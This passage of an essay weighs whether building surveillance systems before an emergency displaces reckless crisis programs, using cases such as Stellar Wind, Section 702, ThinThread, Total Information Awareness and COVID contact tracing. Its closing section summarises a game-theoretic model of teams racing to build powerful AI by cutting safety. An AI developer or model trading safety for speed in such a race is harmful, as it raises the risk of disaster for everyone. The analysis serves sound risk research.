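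An earlier plan shows how a careful design can contribute to a careless one. Levinson-Waldman writes that two years before the attacks, the NSA asked to trace chains of contacts through Americans' telephone records. It offered to mask the numbers unless it obtained a warrant. The Justice Department refused, because analysing the records without a warrant was illegal. After the attacks, Hayden and Vice President Dick Cheney revived the plan without the protections for Americans. (Parts of ThinThread, an NSA prototype from the same period, reportedly went into Stellar Wind too.)

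A defender of preemption could say that the Justice Department should have approved the masked version. The NSA would then have had a working system in September 2001 and might have gone on using it, since it is easier to leave a safeguard out of a plan than to remove one from a system that people rely on. But two senior officials left the safeguard out when they were free to include it, so there is little reason to think they would have kept the masks on if these had slowed the search for another hijacker.

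### Who was right about FISA

When *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005, the administration argued that Congress had already authorised it. The administration said that the 2001 resolution on military force against those responsible for the attacks included the power to intercept their communications. It also argued that FISA would raise serious constitutional questions if the law prevented the president from waging war as he thought best. The administration could cite a special appeals court, which wrote in 2002 that it took for granted the president's inherent authority to conduct warrantless searches for foreign intelligence.

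In a public reply with other constitutional scholars, Cole and Lederman argued that a general resolution on force could not override a specific ban. FISA already had a wartime rule, which allowed fifteen days of surveillance without a warrant. They added that nobody objected to listening to al Qaeda, but that if the president found the law inadequate, he should have asked Congress to change it. Congress was changing FISA that same month, through the Patriot Act. David Kris had been a senior Justice Department official for national security, but his superiors had not told him about the program. He thought it "essentially impossible" to read the resolution as repealing the exclusivity clause.

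The critics have the better argument about the statute, but that makes FISA a worse precedent for preemption. If the administration had been right, Congress could have tried to fix the problem with clearer drafting. But if the statute was already clear, as the critics argue, then the president secretly bypassed a clear law for more than four years.

FISA did have an effect later. By January 2007, the administration had ended the presidential program and moved what remained of it to other authorities, including orders from the FISA court. According to a paper from Brookings, the Washington research institute, the administration then asked Congress for amendments that would at least authorise "what NSA had been doing since the fall of 2001". It argued that thirty years of technological change had artificially widened FISA's reach. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting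 one, the FISA Amendments Act, in 2008.

The crisis project, Stellar Wind, began alongside the early one, FISA, and was later added to it. Judges regained a role, but for much of the surveillance they no longer approved each target. If Stellar Wind would have continued indefinitely without FISA, then FISA was a partial success, because it gave Congress and the courts an existing law to bring the program back under. But FISA didn't prevent the program, since the government had already built the system by then. It's also unclear that the extra system made people much safer. Levinson-Waldman quotes the inspectors general's finding that Stellar Wind was of value in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

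### Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

The most important part of the 2008 law, Section 702, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted their procedures to the FISA court, which could approve them for up to a year. According to official figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the program had about 350,000 targets in 2025. It also collects Americans' communications with those targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The FBI made about 119,000 such searches for Americans' messages in 2022 and 7,400 in 2025.

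Congress had set an expiry date for Section 702. In April 2026, Republicans concerned about privacy helped defeat extensions of five years and eighteen months, and Congress settled for a 45-day extension (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress let the law lapse on 12 June, but collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they run out, and the court had reportedly issued a one-year approval in March. Agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

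If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need individual orders under the original FISA procedures, and the 1978 system will again be the main lawful route. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify what they would lose and look for other ways to collect it. They also wanted the agencies to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". The senators may have had in mind only surveillance that FISA does not regulate. An order that went further would need something like Yoo's constitutional argument, and this time there would be no recent attack to explain the hurry.

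The fight over renewing Section 702 also shows that timing can favour one side. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that a Republican senator planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took office. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" from the new Congress. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

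Section 702's expiry date has worked better than the yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act, because extending it required a new vote in Congress and opponents could use the deadline to demand changes. This supports the principle behind Ackerman's escalator. But the lapse happened without a major attack, and agencies that have lost no access so far have had little reason to build anything else. An attack after March 2027 with Section 702 still expired would be a harder test.

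### Two bills instead of one

In September 1950, early in the Korean War, liberal senators including Harley Kilgore, Paul Douglas and Hubert Humphrey tried to stop one harsh law by proposing another. Senator Pat McCarran wanted to make communist organisations register with the government. The liberals instead proposed detaining suspected spies and saboteurs in a future emergency. Congress enacted both proposals over President Truman's veto, as parts of the Internal Security Act. The liberals' part became the Emergency Detention Act.

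The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCarran Internal Security Act of 1950* calls the detention plan a "poison pill", meaning that its sponsors wanted to make McCarran's bill so extreme that it would fail. It offers no evidence for this motive, and the order of events suggests that they wanted to replace the bill. Kilgore and his allies first offered their plan as a substitute for McCarran's bill, whereas a poison pill has to be part of the bill it is meant to defeat. After the Senate refused the substitute, the detention plan was added to McCarran's bill, and some liberals may then have hoped that it would defeat the combined bill or give Truman another reason to veto it. Humphrey and Douglas nevertheless voted for the combined bill, and later voted to uphold the veto. The plan is best described as a failed substitute that also let nervous senators look tough on communism.

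The attempt to substitute one bill for the other failed because the Senate did not have to choose between them. Registration and detention answered the same fear, but they did not compete for the same money, staff or legal authority, so a legislator worried about communists could vote for both. The case shows that offering a frightened legislature an alternative can add a second measure instead of replacing the first, and anyone who proposes a careful surveillance law to prevent a reckless one runs the same risk. Neither bill came from a calm period, so this case can't show whether an earlier start would have helped.

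The president could use the detention power only after an invasion, a declaration of war or an insurrection in support of a foreign enemy. Its long disuse does not show that it succeeded as a standby power, because the FBI and the Justice Department had a detention plan of their own. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church found in the 1970s that they had kept this secret plan after 1950, with looser standards than those Congress had enacted. In an emergency, officials would have had two systems to choose from, and they had already shown that they preferred the secret one.

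Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act in 1971. Organisations of Japanese Americans, many of whom the government had interned during the Second World War, had opposed the Act. The repealing law also barred the government from detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress. A federal appeals court relied on this provision in 2003 when it ruled against José Padilla's military detention. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year because his lawyers had filed the case in the wrong district, so the ruling did not free him.

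### Emergency money in 1914

Banking offers a more encouraging case. In the panic of 1907, Americans rushed to withdraw their deposits, and banks across the country restricted cash payments. Local associations of banks, called clearing houses, issued substitutes for money, some of doubtful legality. In May 1908, Congress passed the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, which let groups of national banks issue emergency banknotes backed by securities and business loans. Banks had to pay a tax that rose the longer the notes stayed in circulation. The Treasury printed a large supply of the notes in advance and stored it.

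The law was due to expire on 30 June 1914. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 lowered the tax and extended the law by a year, because the new central banks were not ready to open. Five weeks after the original expiry date, Europe was at war. Foreign investors were selling American securities and taking the proceeds in gold, and depositors had good reason to fear another panic like that of 1907. Banks issued more than $380 million in emergency notes, most of them within about three months. This time there was no general restriction on cash payments, and by the middle of 1915 the banks had retired nearly all the notes.

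Several routes to displacement worked together. The notes were ready and legal, and being able to hold them reassured depositors. Demand was also limited, because people stopped asking for cash once they had enough. The tax on the notes rose each month, which gave banks a reason to return them without anyone having to decide that the emergency was over. A surveillance agency has no comparable rising cost, though a legislature could try to create one by charging the agency's budget for each extra month of use.

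The law's effect is easy to overstate. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, which reduced the pressure on the banks. Clearing houses also issued their own certificates again, so the old improvised remedy was used alongside the new one. Within days of the outbreak of war, Congress loosened the restrictions on which banks could issue notes and how many they could issue. Preparation did not preserve the original limits, but the tax remained and was the main reason the measure ended.

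The comparison with surveillance is also loose. Legislators wrote the 1908 law seven months after a panic and could learn from it, whereas nobody has seen the attack that Bostrom wants to prepare for. A clumsier emergency currency might have caused inflation or losses, but it would not have given anyone control over the population.

### Exposure notification

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted smartphone apps to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Some planned centralised systems, in which phones would send data about contacts to a government server. On 10 April, Apple and Google announced an alternative called exposure notification, in which nearby phones exchange random codes over Bluetooth. When a user tests positive and agrees to share their codes, other phones download them and check for a match themselves, so the server never receives a list of who met whom.

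Several governments dropped their own designs. Germany switched to the decentralised approach in late April. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May and abandoned it on 18 June. The app it released in England and Wales that September used the Apple and Google system. Norway suspended a centralised app that also recorded location, and later replaced it with one based on the same system.

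This was displacement, but calm had little to do with it. Apple and Google began their project during the same emergency as the governments, and later than some of them. They prevailed because they controlled the software on nearly all the world's smartphones. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, so the British app could not reliably detect many iPhones. Public health authorities could avoid that problem by using the companies' exposure notification system, if they accepted its privacy rules. If there was an early project, it was the operating systems, which the companies had built years before for other purposes.

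Controlling a component that rivals need is a stronger form of exclusivity than FISA's, because a president can claim constitutional authority to override a statute, but that claim cannot make a phone detect a signal. A builder of a standby surveillance system could look for a similar component. That control would still fail against a government that can compel the company that makes the component to change its software, or get what it wants from other data. Singapore kept a centralised app, and in January 2021 its government confirmed that police could use the data in criminal investigations.

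France also kept a centralised app, and its digital minister publicly asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction. French officials saw two foreign companies overruling an elected government on public health, while privacy researchers who had campaigned for the decentralised design saw an effective safeguard. Both descriptions are accurate. If a frightened government cannot remove a technical limit, voters cannot remove it either, and whoever controls the limit has considerable power.

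### Why successes are hard to find

Two of these cases favour displacement and two count mostly against it, but this split is not an estimate of how often displacement works, because a crisis project that never begins leaves few records. It has no budget, whistleblowers or inspector general's report. At most, an official may have written a memo saying that the existing system is good enough. Investigators wrote thousands of pages about Stellar Wind because it went ahead.

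A hypothetical example shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose twenty governments face a crisis with an early system already in place, and the system displaces a crisis project in ten cases. If historians notice nine of the ten failures but only two of the ten successes, the system will seem to have displaced a crisis project in 2 of 11 cases, or 18 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

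Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction, by hiding failures. Between October 2001 and December 2005, an outside observer would have counted FISA as a success. The court was approving applications, Congress had amended the statute in public, and no rival program was visible. If secrecy hid eight of the ten failures in the example, historians would find two failures and two successes and get the correct rate of 50 per cent, without being able to tell that the errors had cancelled out.

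The successes that do become visible are also unusual, because an early project that kept a later one from ever starting would be the hardest kind to document. The British government built and tested a centralised app before giving it up, which left a clear record. If Apple and Google had offered their system a year earlier, British officials might never have started building their own, and there would be no abandoned app to study.

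The lack of a crisis project is little proof that an early project prevented one, unless there is evidence that officials would otherwise have wanted one. Historians can look for that evidence in draft laws, rejected budget requests and internal arguments about whether existing powers were enough. They can also compare similar emergencies before and after the early project, such as the panics of 1907 and 1914, although no two panics are quite alike. For surveillance, many of the documents needed to answer the question are classified, and the agencies that hold them have an interest in how people judge their systems.

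## Whether safeguards survive an emergency

Suppose a frightened government uses an early surveillance system instead of building another, as the system's builders hoped. Society benefits only if the limits on its use stay in place. If officials can quickly remove them, the early system may be as dangerous as the project it replaces.

Legislators can repeal time limits and voting rules. Engineers can also build limits into the system itself, and these may be harder to undo.

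### How officials could remove a safeguard

People building a government database of who called whom could protect citizens in several ways. They could make a rule that analysts need a court order to look anyone up. They could write software that hides names until an analyst enters a court order number. They could encrypt the names and split the key among several independent parties, so that no single party can read them. Or they could leave citizens' calls out of the database.

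| Safeguard | What officials must do to remove it | What they can then see |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Change it, reinterpret it or ignore it | Every stored record, at once |
| A switch in software | Order an administrator to change a setting | Every stored record, within hours or days |
| A split key | Win over, compel or replace enough keyholders | Every stored record, once enough keyholders give in |
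| No collection | Install equipment and start collecting | Only records from that day on |

Officials can remove a rule in secret. Turning off a software safeguard takes at least one engineer, who may object or leave a trace in a log. If the key to the data is split with people outside the agency, officials need their help to use it, and one of them may alert a court or a newspaper. If the agency never collected the data, even a unanimous government can't recover it later, unless a telephone company has kept its own records.

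A split key protects old records better than new ones. Officials who control the collection equipment can copy new data before it is encrypted, and then they don't need the keyholders. To prevent this, outsiders would also have to control the equipment.

The keyholders must be independent in their judgement as well as in their formal status. Suppose five people hold parts of a key and any three can unlock the records. If each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper demand during a mild scare, the chance that at least three give in is less than 1 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance during a severe panic, the lock fails about 99 times in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lock that seems very strong in ordinary years can be nearly useless in a severe panic, because the same fear acts on all the keyholders.

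Requiring all five keyholders would reduce the failure rate in the severe panic to 59 per cent. But if each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing, it would also block 23 per cent of proper searches, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a lock that needs only three. Officials hunting for a pathogen would not tolerate the stricter lock for long.

The strongest safeguard is to avoid collecting the data at all, but a system against Bostrom's black balls is least able to adopt it because it has to watch nearly everyone. Its builders could still have devices analyse what they record and then delete it, which would at least deny a later ruler an archive.

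### Structured transparency

Bostrom had in mind a safeguard he called "structured transparency". It would require the consent of several independent parties and show a decision-maker only the specific information she legitimately needed, with names and other details hidden where the purpose allowed. He suggested only that there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that could watch everybody, do its official job very well and also be "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

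Structured transparency applies to more than surveillance. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, defined it as the degree to which a system enforces standards set in advance about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

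They divided the problem into five parts, which the dog can also illustrate:

- **Input privacy:** the dog checks the bag without the handler seeing inside.
- **Output privacy:** the handler can't work out from the dog's reaction what else the bag contains.
- **Input verification:** the handler knows that this is the bag the passenger brought.
- **Output verification:** an inspector can use planted samples to test whether the dog reacts to explosives and nothing else.
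- **Flow governance:** the people with a stake in the search control any change to it, such as which smells the trainers teach the dog.

Flow governance is the part most at risk in an emergency. A government that wants more from the dog can have the trainers teach it to react to drugs or large amounts of cash as well. The handler still sees nothing inside the bags, and passengers notice no difference. Only an inspector who thought to test for the new smells would find out.

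Digital systems can use cryptography for the same purpose. In secure multi-party computation, several parties work together to calculate an answer from data that none of them can read. An agency could compare a list of suspects with a telephone company's records and learn only which names matched. Trask and colleagues noted that such methods can in theory carry out any computation but require a great deal of computing or communication. They also noted that in 2020 the field still lacked general-purpose software. Monitoring a whole population's video in real time would be far more demanding than matching a list.

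These methods would help with an old problem, which the paper calls the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who inspects everything the watchers see becomes another person who can misuse it. With the right cryptography, an auditor could check, without seeing the data, that a system had run only approved searches. In the High-tech Panopticon, human supervisors watch the freedom officers, so this kind of auditing would reduce the number of people with access to everyone's lives.

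Once data leaks, technical limits can't control what people do with their copies. Trask and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever fully solve this "copy problem". A single emergency exception could therefore undo years of protection. If officials decrypt the whole database for one week and keep a copy, restoring the encryption afterwards will protect only records added later.

The tools also don't limit what a system is used for. Trask and colleagues pointed out that a malevolent company could keep its users' data perfectly encrypted while learning how to manipulate those users. A government could likewise use a flawless split-key system to search for dissidents, if the keyholders agreed that dissidents were a threat.

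### Sanchez's warning

The warning that Bostrom quotes comes from a dispute in June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about the NSA. Two libertarian scholars had defended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, partly because critics could not point to any abuse. Julian Sanchez replied on the blog of the Cato Institute, where he and one of the two worked. He thought people should ask whether a surveillance system gives the state too much power over citizens, even if they have no objection to its current use.

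Sanchez imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let officials switch them on only with a warrant. In his example, officials obeyed the law scrupulously for many years. He warned that the camera system would still be "difficult to dismantle" and would give too much control to anyone who later turned it against the public, whether out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. On his view, the officials' clean record gives little reassurance, because other people may later take charge.

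A year later, in Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014), Sanchez explained that he wanted limits in the architecture as well as the law because "rules can change far more quickly in times of panic than architectures can". His example was the wiretap. In the United States, officials normally take a court order to a telephone company, whose lawyers read it and whose technicians connect the line. Vodafone had just reported that governments in six countries demanded direct access to its network so they could listen without involving the company.

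Direct access is faster and more secret, but it removes the outsiders who might notice a sudden increase in surveillance, and it leaves all the records with the government. Sanchez pointed out that when fear was highest after 9/11, American companies obeyed presidential directives that bypassed the courts, but they later began to insist on court orders. He thought it extremely likely that the programs would have run without the court for much longer if the government hadn't needed the companies.

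Two contributors to the same debate trusted the law more. Benjamin Wittes thought legal restraints mattered most, and argued that they had worked well against ordinary police. Carrie Cordero thought that subverting the NSA's safeguards would take either a large conspiracy or massive incompetence by elected officials. Stellar Wind is evidence against Cordero's view, since a small group of officials bypassed the statute for years. It's weaker evidence against Wittes's view, because the law eventually brought much of the program back under court oversight.

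Sanchez's point about speed can also support an early project. If architectures change slowly, restraints built into a system's architecture should last through the worst weeks of a panic, whereas a system built during the panic will have whatever architecture officials want. But an engineer may be able to disable a privacy filter in a day. Dismantling the whole system would take much longer, because it means overcoming opposition from the agency that runs it, the contractors who maintain it and the officials who rely on it.

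Such programs can be dismantled, though. The one Sanchez was criticising began in secret in 2001. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, only after an enormous leak, and the NSA shut down a narrower replacement in 2019.

### ThinThread

ThinThread, an NSA prototype from the late 1990s, comes closest to a direct test of whether technical safeguards survive. Its builders began before the emergency and put privacy protections into the software. According to Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, a small team that included Bill Binney, Ed Loomis and Kirk Wiebe had a working version by 1999. They wanted to find important messages in rapidly growing digital traffic without storing all of it.

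The builders say that ThinThread scanned the traffic for foreign suspects who were in touch with Americans, encrypted and stored those communications, and did not collect the rest. In 2006 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that analysts could ask to decrypt an American's data once they had evidence of a threat, and that the system automatically monitored how they handled the data.

A congressional staff member, Diane Roark, helped steer about $3 million to the project. But Michael Hayden, who became the NSA's director in 1999, preferred Trailblazer, a larger program that relied on outside companies. The team still installed ThinThread at a test site, where it worked on a real target from November 2000. The NSA ended ThinThread's development three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

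Loomis says that within days of the attacks, managers ordered engineers to put key components of ThinThread into what became Stellar Wind, without the software that protected Americans' constitutional rights. Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired at the end of October. In September 2002, they and Roark complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste, fraud and abuse in the Trailblazer program.

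Hayden gives a very different account in his memoir, which Just Security quotes at length. His best technical advisers told him that parts of ThinThread were elegant, but "it just wouldn't scale". At a satellite station in Yakima, Washington, the agency needed several months to train the system on one target out of potentially thousands. He says it then performed little better than a person would have and produced too many false alarms. He also says the NSA's lawyers told the program's supporters that no system could legally do what ThinThread was meant to do with Americans' data.

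Patrick Eddington, who wrote the *Just Security* article, is a critic of Hayden and sued to obtain the inspector general's report. He says the report contradicts Hayden on several points, including whether ThinThread could scale and what the lawyers had said. An analyst who had used it told the investigators that it gave him intelligence he could not get before. But before the attacks, the Justice Department had refused to let the NSA trace contacts through Americans' masked telephone records, which partly supports Hayden on the law.

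Even if Hayden's engineering objections are correct, they don't rebut Loomis's claim. A system too immature to deploy may still contain a useful component. And if lawyers considered ThinThread illegal even with encryption, they had more reason to object to an unencrypted version. After the attacks, the administration changed its view of what the president could lawfully order, and that made the protections dispensable.

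The public version of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) has long passages blacked out, including most of the main findings. Eddington, who obtained a less heavily censored copy, writes that the inspector general judged ThinThread the better solution, wanted the NSA to deploy it and found that managers had deliberately excluded it as an alternative to Trailblazer. *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, by the watchdog group POGO, which had obtained an earlier release, also treats the audit as support for the complaint. The NSA strongly disputed the findings. Many interviewees asked the auditors to withhold their names for fear of reprisals from management.

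The audit also summarises an assessment from March 2002 that gives some support to both sides. It found that work with the pilot site was going smoothly and that the development procedures were effective. But ThinThread had no user manual, too few staff for a wider rollout and no clear statement of its goals, so nobody could tell whether it had succeeded. ThinThread seems to have been a promising prototype that was not ready for use across the agency.

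The Department of Defense Inspector General was investigating how the NSA had acquired the two systems, not how it later used their parts. His findings make the builders more credible as witnesses, but they don't settle whether the agency removed the protections. The evidence that it did comes mainly from people who had lost a bitter dispute with their employer, though their accounts are consistent with how Stellar Wind operated.

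Even if Loomis is right, the case proves less than critics of surveillance might hope, because the NSA never fully deployed ThinThread. No large group of analysts depended on the protected version, and no court or congressional committee held part of a key. The only people strongly attached to the safeguards were ThinThread's builders and a few allies, most of whom soon left.

ThinThread's analysis apparently worked without its privacy software, so managers could use the analysis and drop the software. A builder who expects this could make the analysis depend on the protections, for example by writing a search program that can read only encrypted data. Officials would then have to rewrite the program to use it without the safeguards. A determined agency would do this eventually, but perhaps not in the first month of an emergency.

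### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness began after 9/11, yet it too included work on privacy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set up an office for it in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. The program was meant to find signs of terrorist plots in many kinds of records, such as travel, purchases and communications. DARPA also paid for research on a "privacy appliance", a device between the analysts and the databases that would conceal people's identities, reveal them only to someone with the right authority and log every search.

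The program became a public scandal in November 2002, and DARPA later replaced the word "Total" in its name with "Terrorism". After three senators raised concerns, the Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed it. His December 2003 report concluded that the technology could be valuable against terrorism, but that DARPA should have done more to minimise the possibility of government abuse. He did not find that anyone's privacy had been violated. He recommended formally assessing the effects on privacy before such research continued, and appointing an official as privacy ombudsman.

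The Pentagon's director of research accepted both recommendations, but said that assessments should cover specific uses and be done before each tool went into operation. He said researchers had protected privacy during development by using only intelligence data and synthetic data, meaning records of invented people. The inspector general wanted the assessments to start earlier, because the department might otherwise need costly revisions. In an emergency, moving a tool from research into use is likely to be the most rushed stage, so engineers may never add a safeguard they have left until then.

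DARPA's director also wanted the report to state that the agency was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The inspector general replied that senior officials had clearly indicated in briefings that both intelligence and law enforcement agencies might use it. Officials already disagreed about who would use the system, though it had no operational users yet.

Before the report appeared, Congress cut off funding for most of the program in a law dated 30 September 2003, but a classified annex let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that central parts of the program had moved, under new names and without the privacy research, to a research organisation based at the NSA.

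Critics of early projects see this as a repeat of ThinThread, because the government again kept the analytical tools and dropped the protections. It also fits Sanchez's warning, because the program continued after Congress publicly abolished it. If lawmakers can't tell whether they have ended a system, they can hardly enforce limits on its use.

A defender of preemption can draw the opposite lesson, that opponents might have done more good by keeping the program and insisting on the privacy appliance. Congress abolished the version that had a public budget, an inspector general and a research team working on privacy, while the secret version survived. But Stellar Wind had already been running for almost two years when Congress acted. The careful public program had not displaced it in that time, and there is little reason to think it would have done so later.

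Total Information Awareness also shows that an emergency doesn't always prevent people from designing safeguards or objecting to their absence. Its managers paid for privacy research within two years of 9/11, and Congress, still worried about terrorism, voted to stop the program.

### An Israeli database and a Singaporean app

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a simpler safeguard, a promise to use data for only one purpose. Since 2002, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had been collecting call and location records from the country's telephone companies for use against terrorism. In March 2020, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed using these records to find people who had been near someone with the virus. A parliamentary subcommittee wanted more time to examine the plan, but the cabinet approved it overnight through emergency regulations, without waiting for parliament.

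Within days, on 19 March, the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop unless parliament set up committees to supervise it, which parliament did. In April the court ruled that the government needed a proper statute, and parliament passed one in July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with ordinary contact tracers. The cabinet revived the tracking by emergency regulation that November, when the Omicron variant appeared, but dropped it after less than a week.

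The Shin Bet's database served as a standby capability because it was ready when a new emergency came. The government therefore had little need to build another system, although the health ministry also released a voluntary app. But reusing the database meant dropping the safeguard that limited its purpose, which lasted only a few days once the government wanted to use the database for something else. Judges took about a year to restore most of that limit. Because the database already existed, the cabinet could switch the tracking back on within days when the next variant arrived.

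The tool was also poorly suited to its new task. Israel's state comptroller reported in October 2020 that about 3.5 per cent of the people the Shin Bet sent into quarantine were infected, compared with 24 per cent of those human contact tracers found. According to Israeli press reports, even the head of the Shin Bet opposed a law that would make the work permanent.

In Singapore, the safeguard was weaker than people believed. In March 2020, the government introduced TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, and a minister promised that officials would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021, almost four-fifths of residents were using the app or a wearable token that did the same job. That month, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure, and the government confirmed that they had already done so in a murder case.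 The police had this power before the app existed and the promise had never limited it, so they could get the data without anyone removing the safeguard.

After public anger, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The government closed the system in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records it kept for the murder case.

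The law broke the original promise, but it gave users more legal protection than they'd had at the start. Singapore thus strengthened a safeguard during an emergency, which the simplest version of the ratchet thesis would not predict. This was possible because people knew that the app existed, carried it with them and could stop using it. They would have had no such influence over a system that collected their data without their help.

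In both countries, the information was in a form that officials could read for another purpose. The Apple and Google system kept no central list of contacts, so a government could not have done this just by changing a rule, although it could still have seized individual phones.

### When the builder keeps some control

A builder who stays involved after handing over a system may be able to enforce its limits, but a government may regard that ability as a threat. The AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel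 designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. The dispute is about a supplier's terms, not a standby surveillance system, and no sudden attack explains the government's position. But it shows why lasting safeguards are difficult to build. If officials can't remove a limit by themselves, someone else must keep some control, and officials may treat that control as a reason to find another supplier.

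## Whether an early project prompts others to build

Even if a surveillance system kept its safeguards for decades and displaced a crisis project at home, it could still increase the danger elsewhere, because other governments might copy it without the safeguards. Bostrom mentions this possibility in an endnote but doesn't say how the copying would happen. An early project could prove that such a system works, spread the knowledge and equipment for building one, or frighten rivals into wanting their own.

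### Proof, suppliers and fear

An early project influences other governments most when their officials doubt that such a system would work. A government may hesitate to spend billions on software meant to pick out a few plotters among millions of people. Once another country has such a system, officials who want one can point to it when they ask for money, even if its design is secret. A respected democracy that builds first will also find it harder to condemn countries that copy it. But a system kept on standby is weaker evidence than one in full use, because nobody has seen it stop an attack.

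Knowledge and equipment spread through engineers who change jobs and companies that sell to many customers. In the 1990s, the United States and several European countries began requiring telephone networks to support lawful wiretaps, and manufacturers built the function into their standard equipment. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used that function to listen to about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had received the wiretapping software in a routine upgrade but had not bought the separate program that managed and logged wiretaps. Although this was a break-in rather than a government building its own system, it shows how a capability can reach another country without the safeguards designed for it.

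How much a surveillance system alarms other countries depends on whether it threatens them. A country that watches its own streets alarms its neighbours less than one that builds a bomb, but it could use the same sensors and software to catch their spies or read their messages. A country that fears a pathogen released abroad also has a strong reason to push other countries to build their own systems, and it can't guarantee how those governments will use them.

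### Calm at home and alarm abroad

An early project prevents a crash program at home because a frightened government can use the system it already has. A foreign government frightened by the same attack has no such system, and may start a crash program when it sees that its neighbour does. Discovering the early project could also alarm a rival enough to start one, even without an attack.

In the first case of the model, the early project lowered the risk of tyranny at home from 6 to 4.3 per cent. Suppose another country starts with the same 6 per cent risk, from a 30 per cent chance of a crisis project and a 20 per cent chance that it ends in tyranny. If the early project raises the chance of a crisis project there from 30 to 39 per cent, the risk of tyranny there rises by 1.8 points, which cancels the gain at home. With ten such countries, a rise from 30 to 31 per cent in each would cancel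 it. No one could detect so small a change, and the builders answer to voters at home, who don't face the added risk abroad.

Copying could also help if it includes the safeguards. Suppose a better design lowers the chance that a crisis project in the country next door ends in tyranny from 20 to 15 per cent. The risk there would then be slightly below 6 per cent again, even with more crisis projects. But a government in a hurry has more reason to copy the cameras than the consent rules.

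### A model of a race

Builders may also react to each other before anyone has finished. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. They thought the model could apply to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever builds them first.

Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its project succeeds, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' safety makes no difference to the outcome.

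A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker team would give up all its precautions to win, since losing is as bad as a disaster, and this would give it a score of 1.1. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep a safety level of only about 0.3, so it wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.6, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would be 20 per cent. If enmity fell to 0.5 with the original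 capabilities, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6, because the weaker team would gain nothing by cutting its safety far enough to catch up.

The paper's formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows which teams will be strong. The table assumes that capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2 and that enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
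|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

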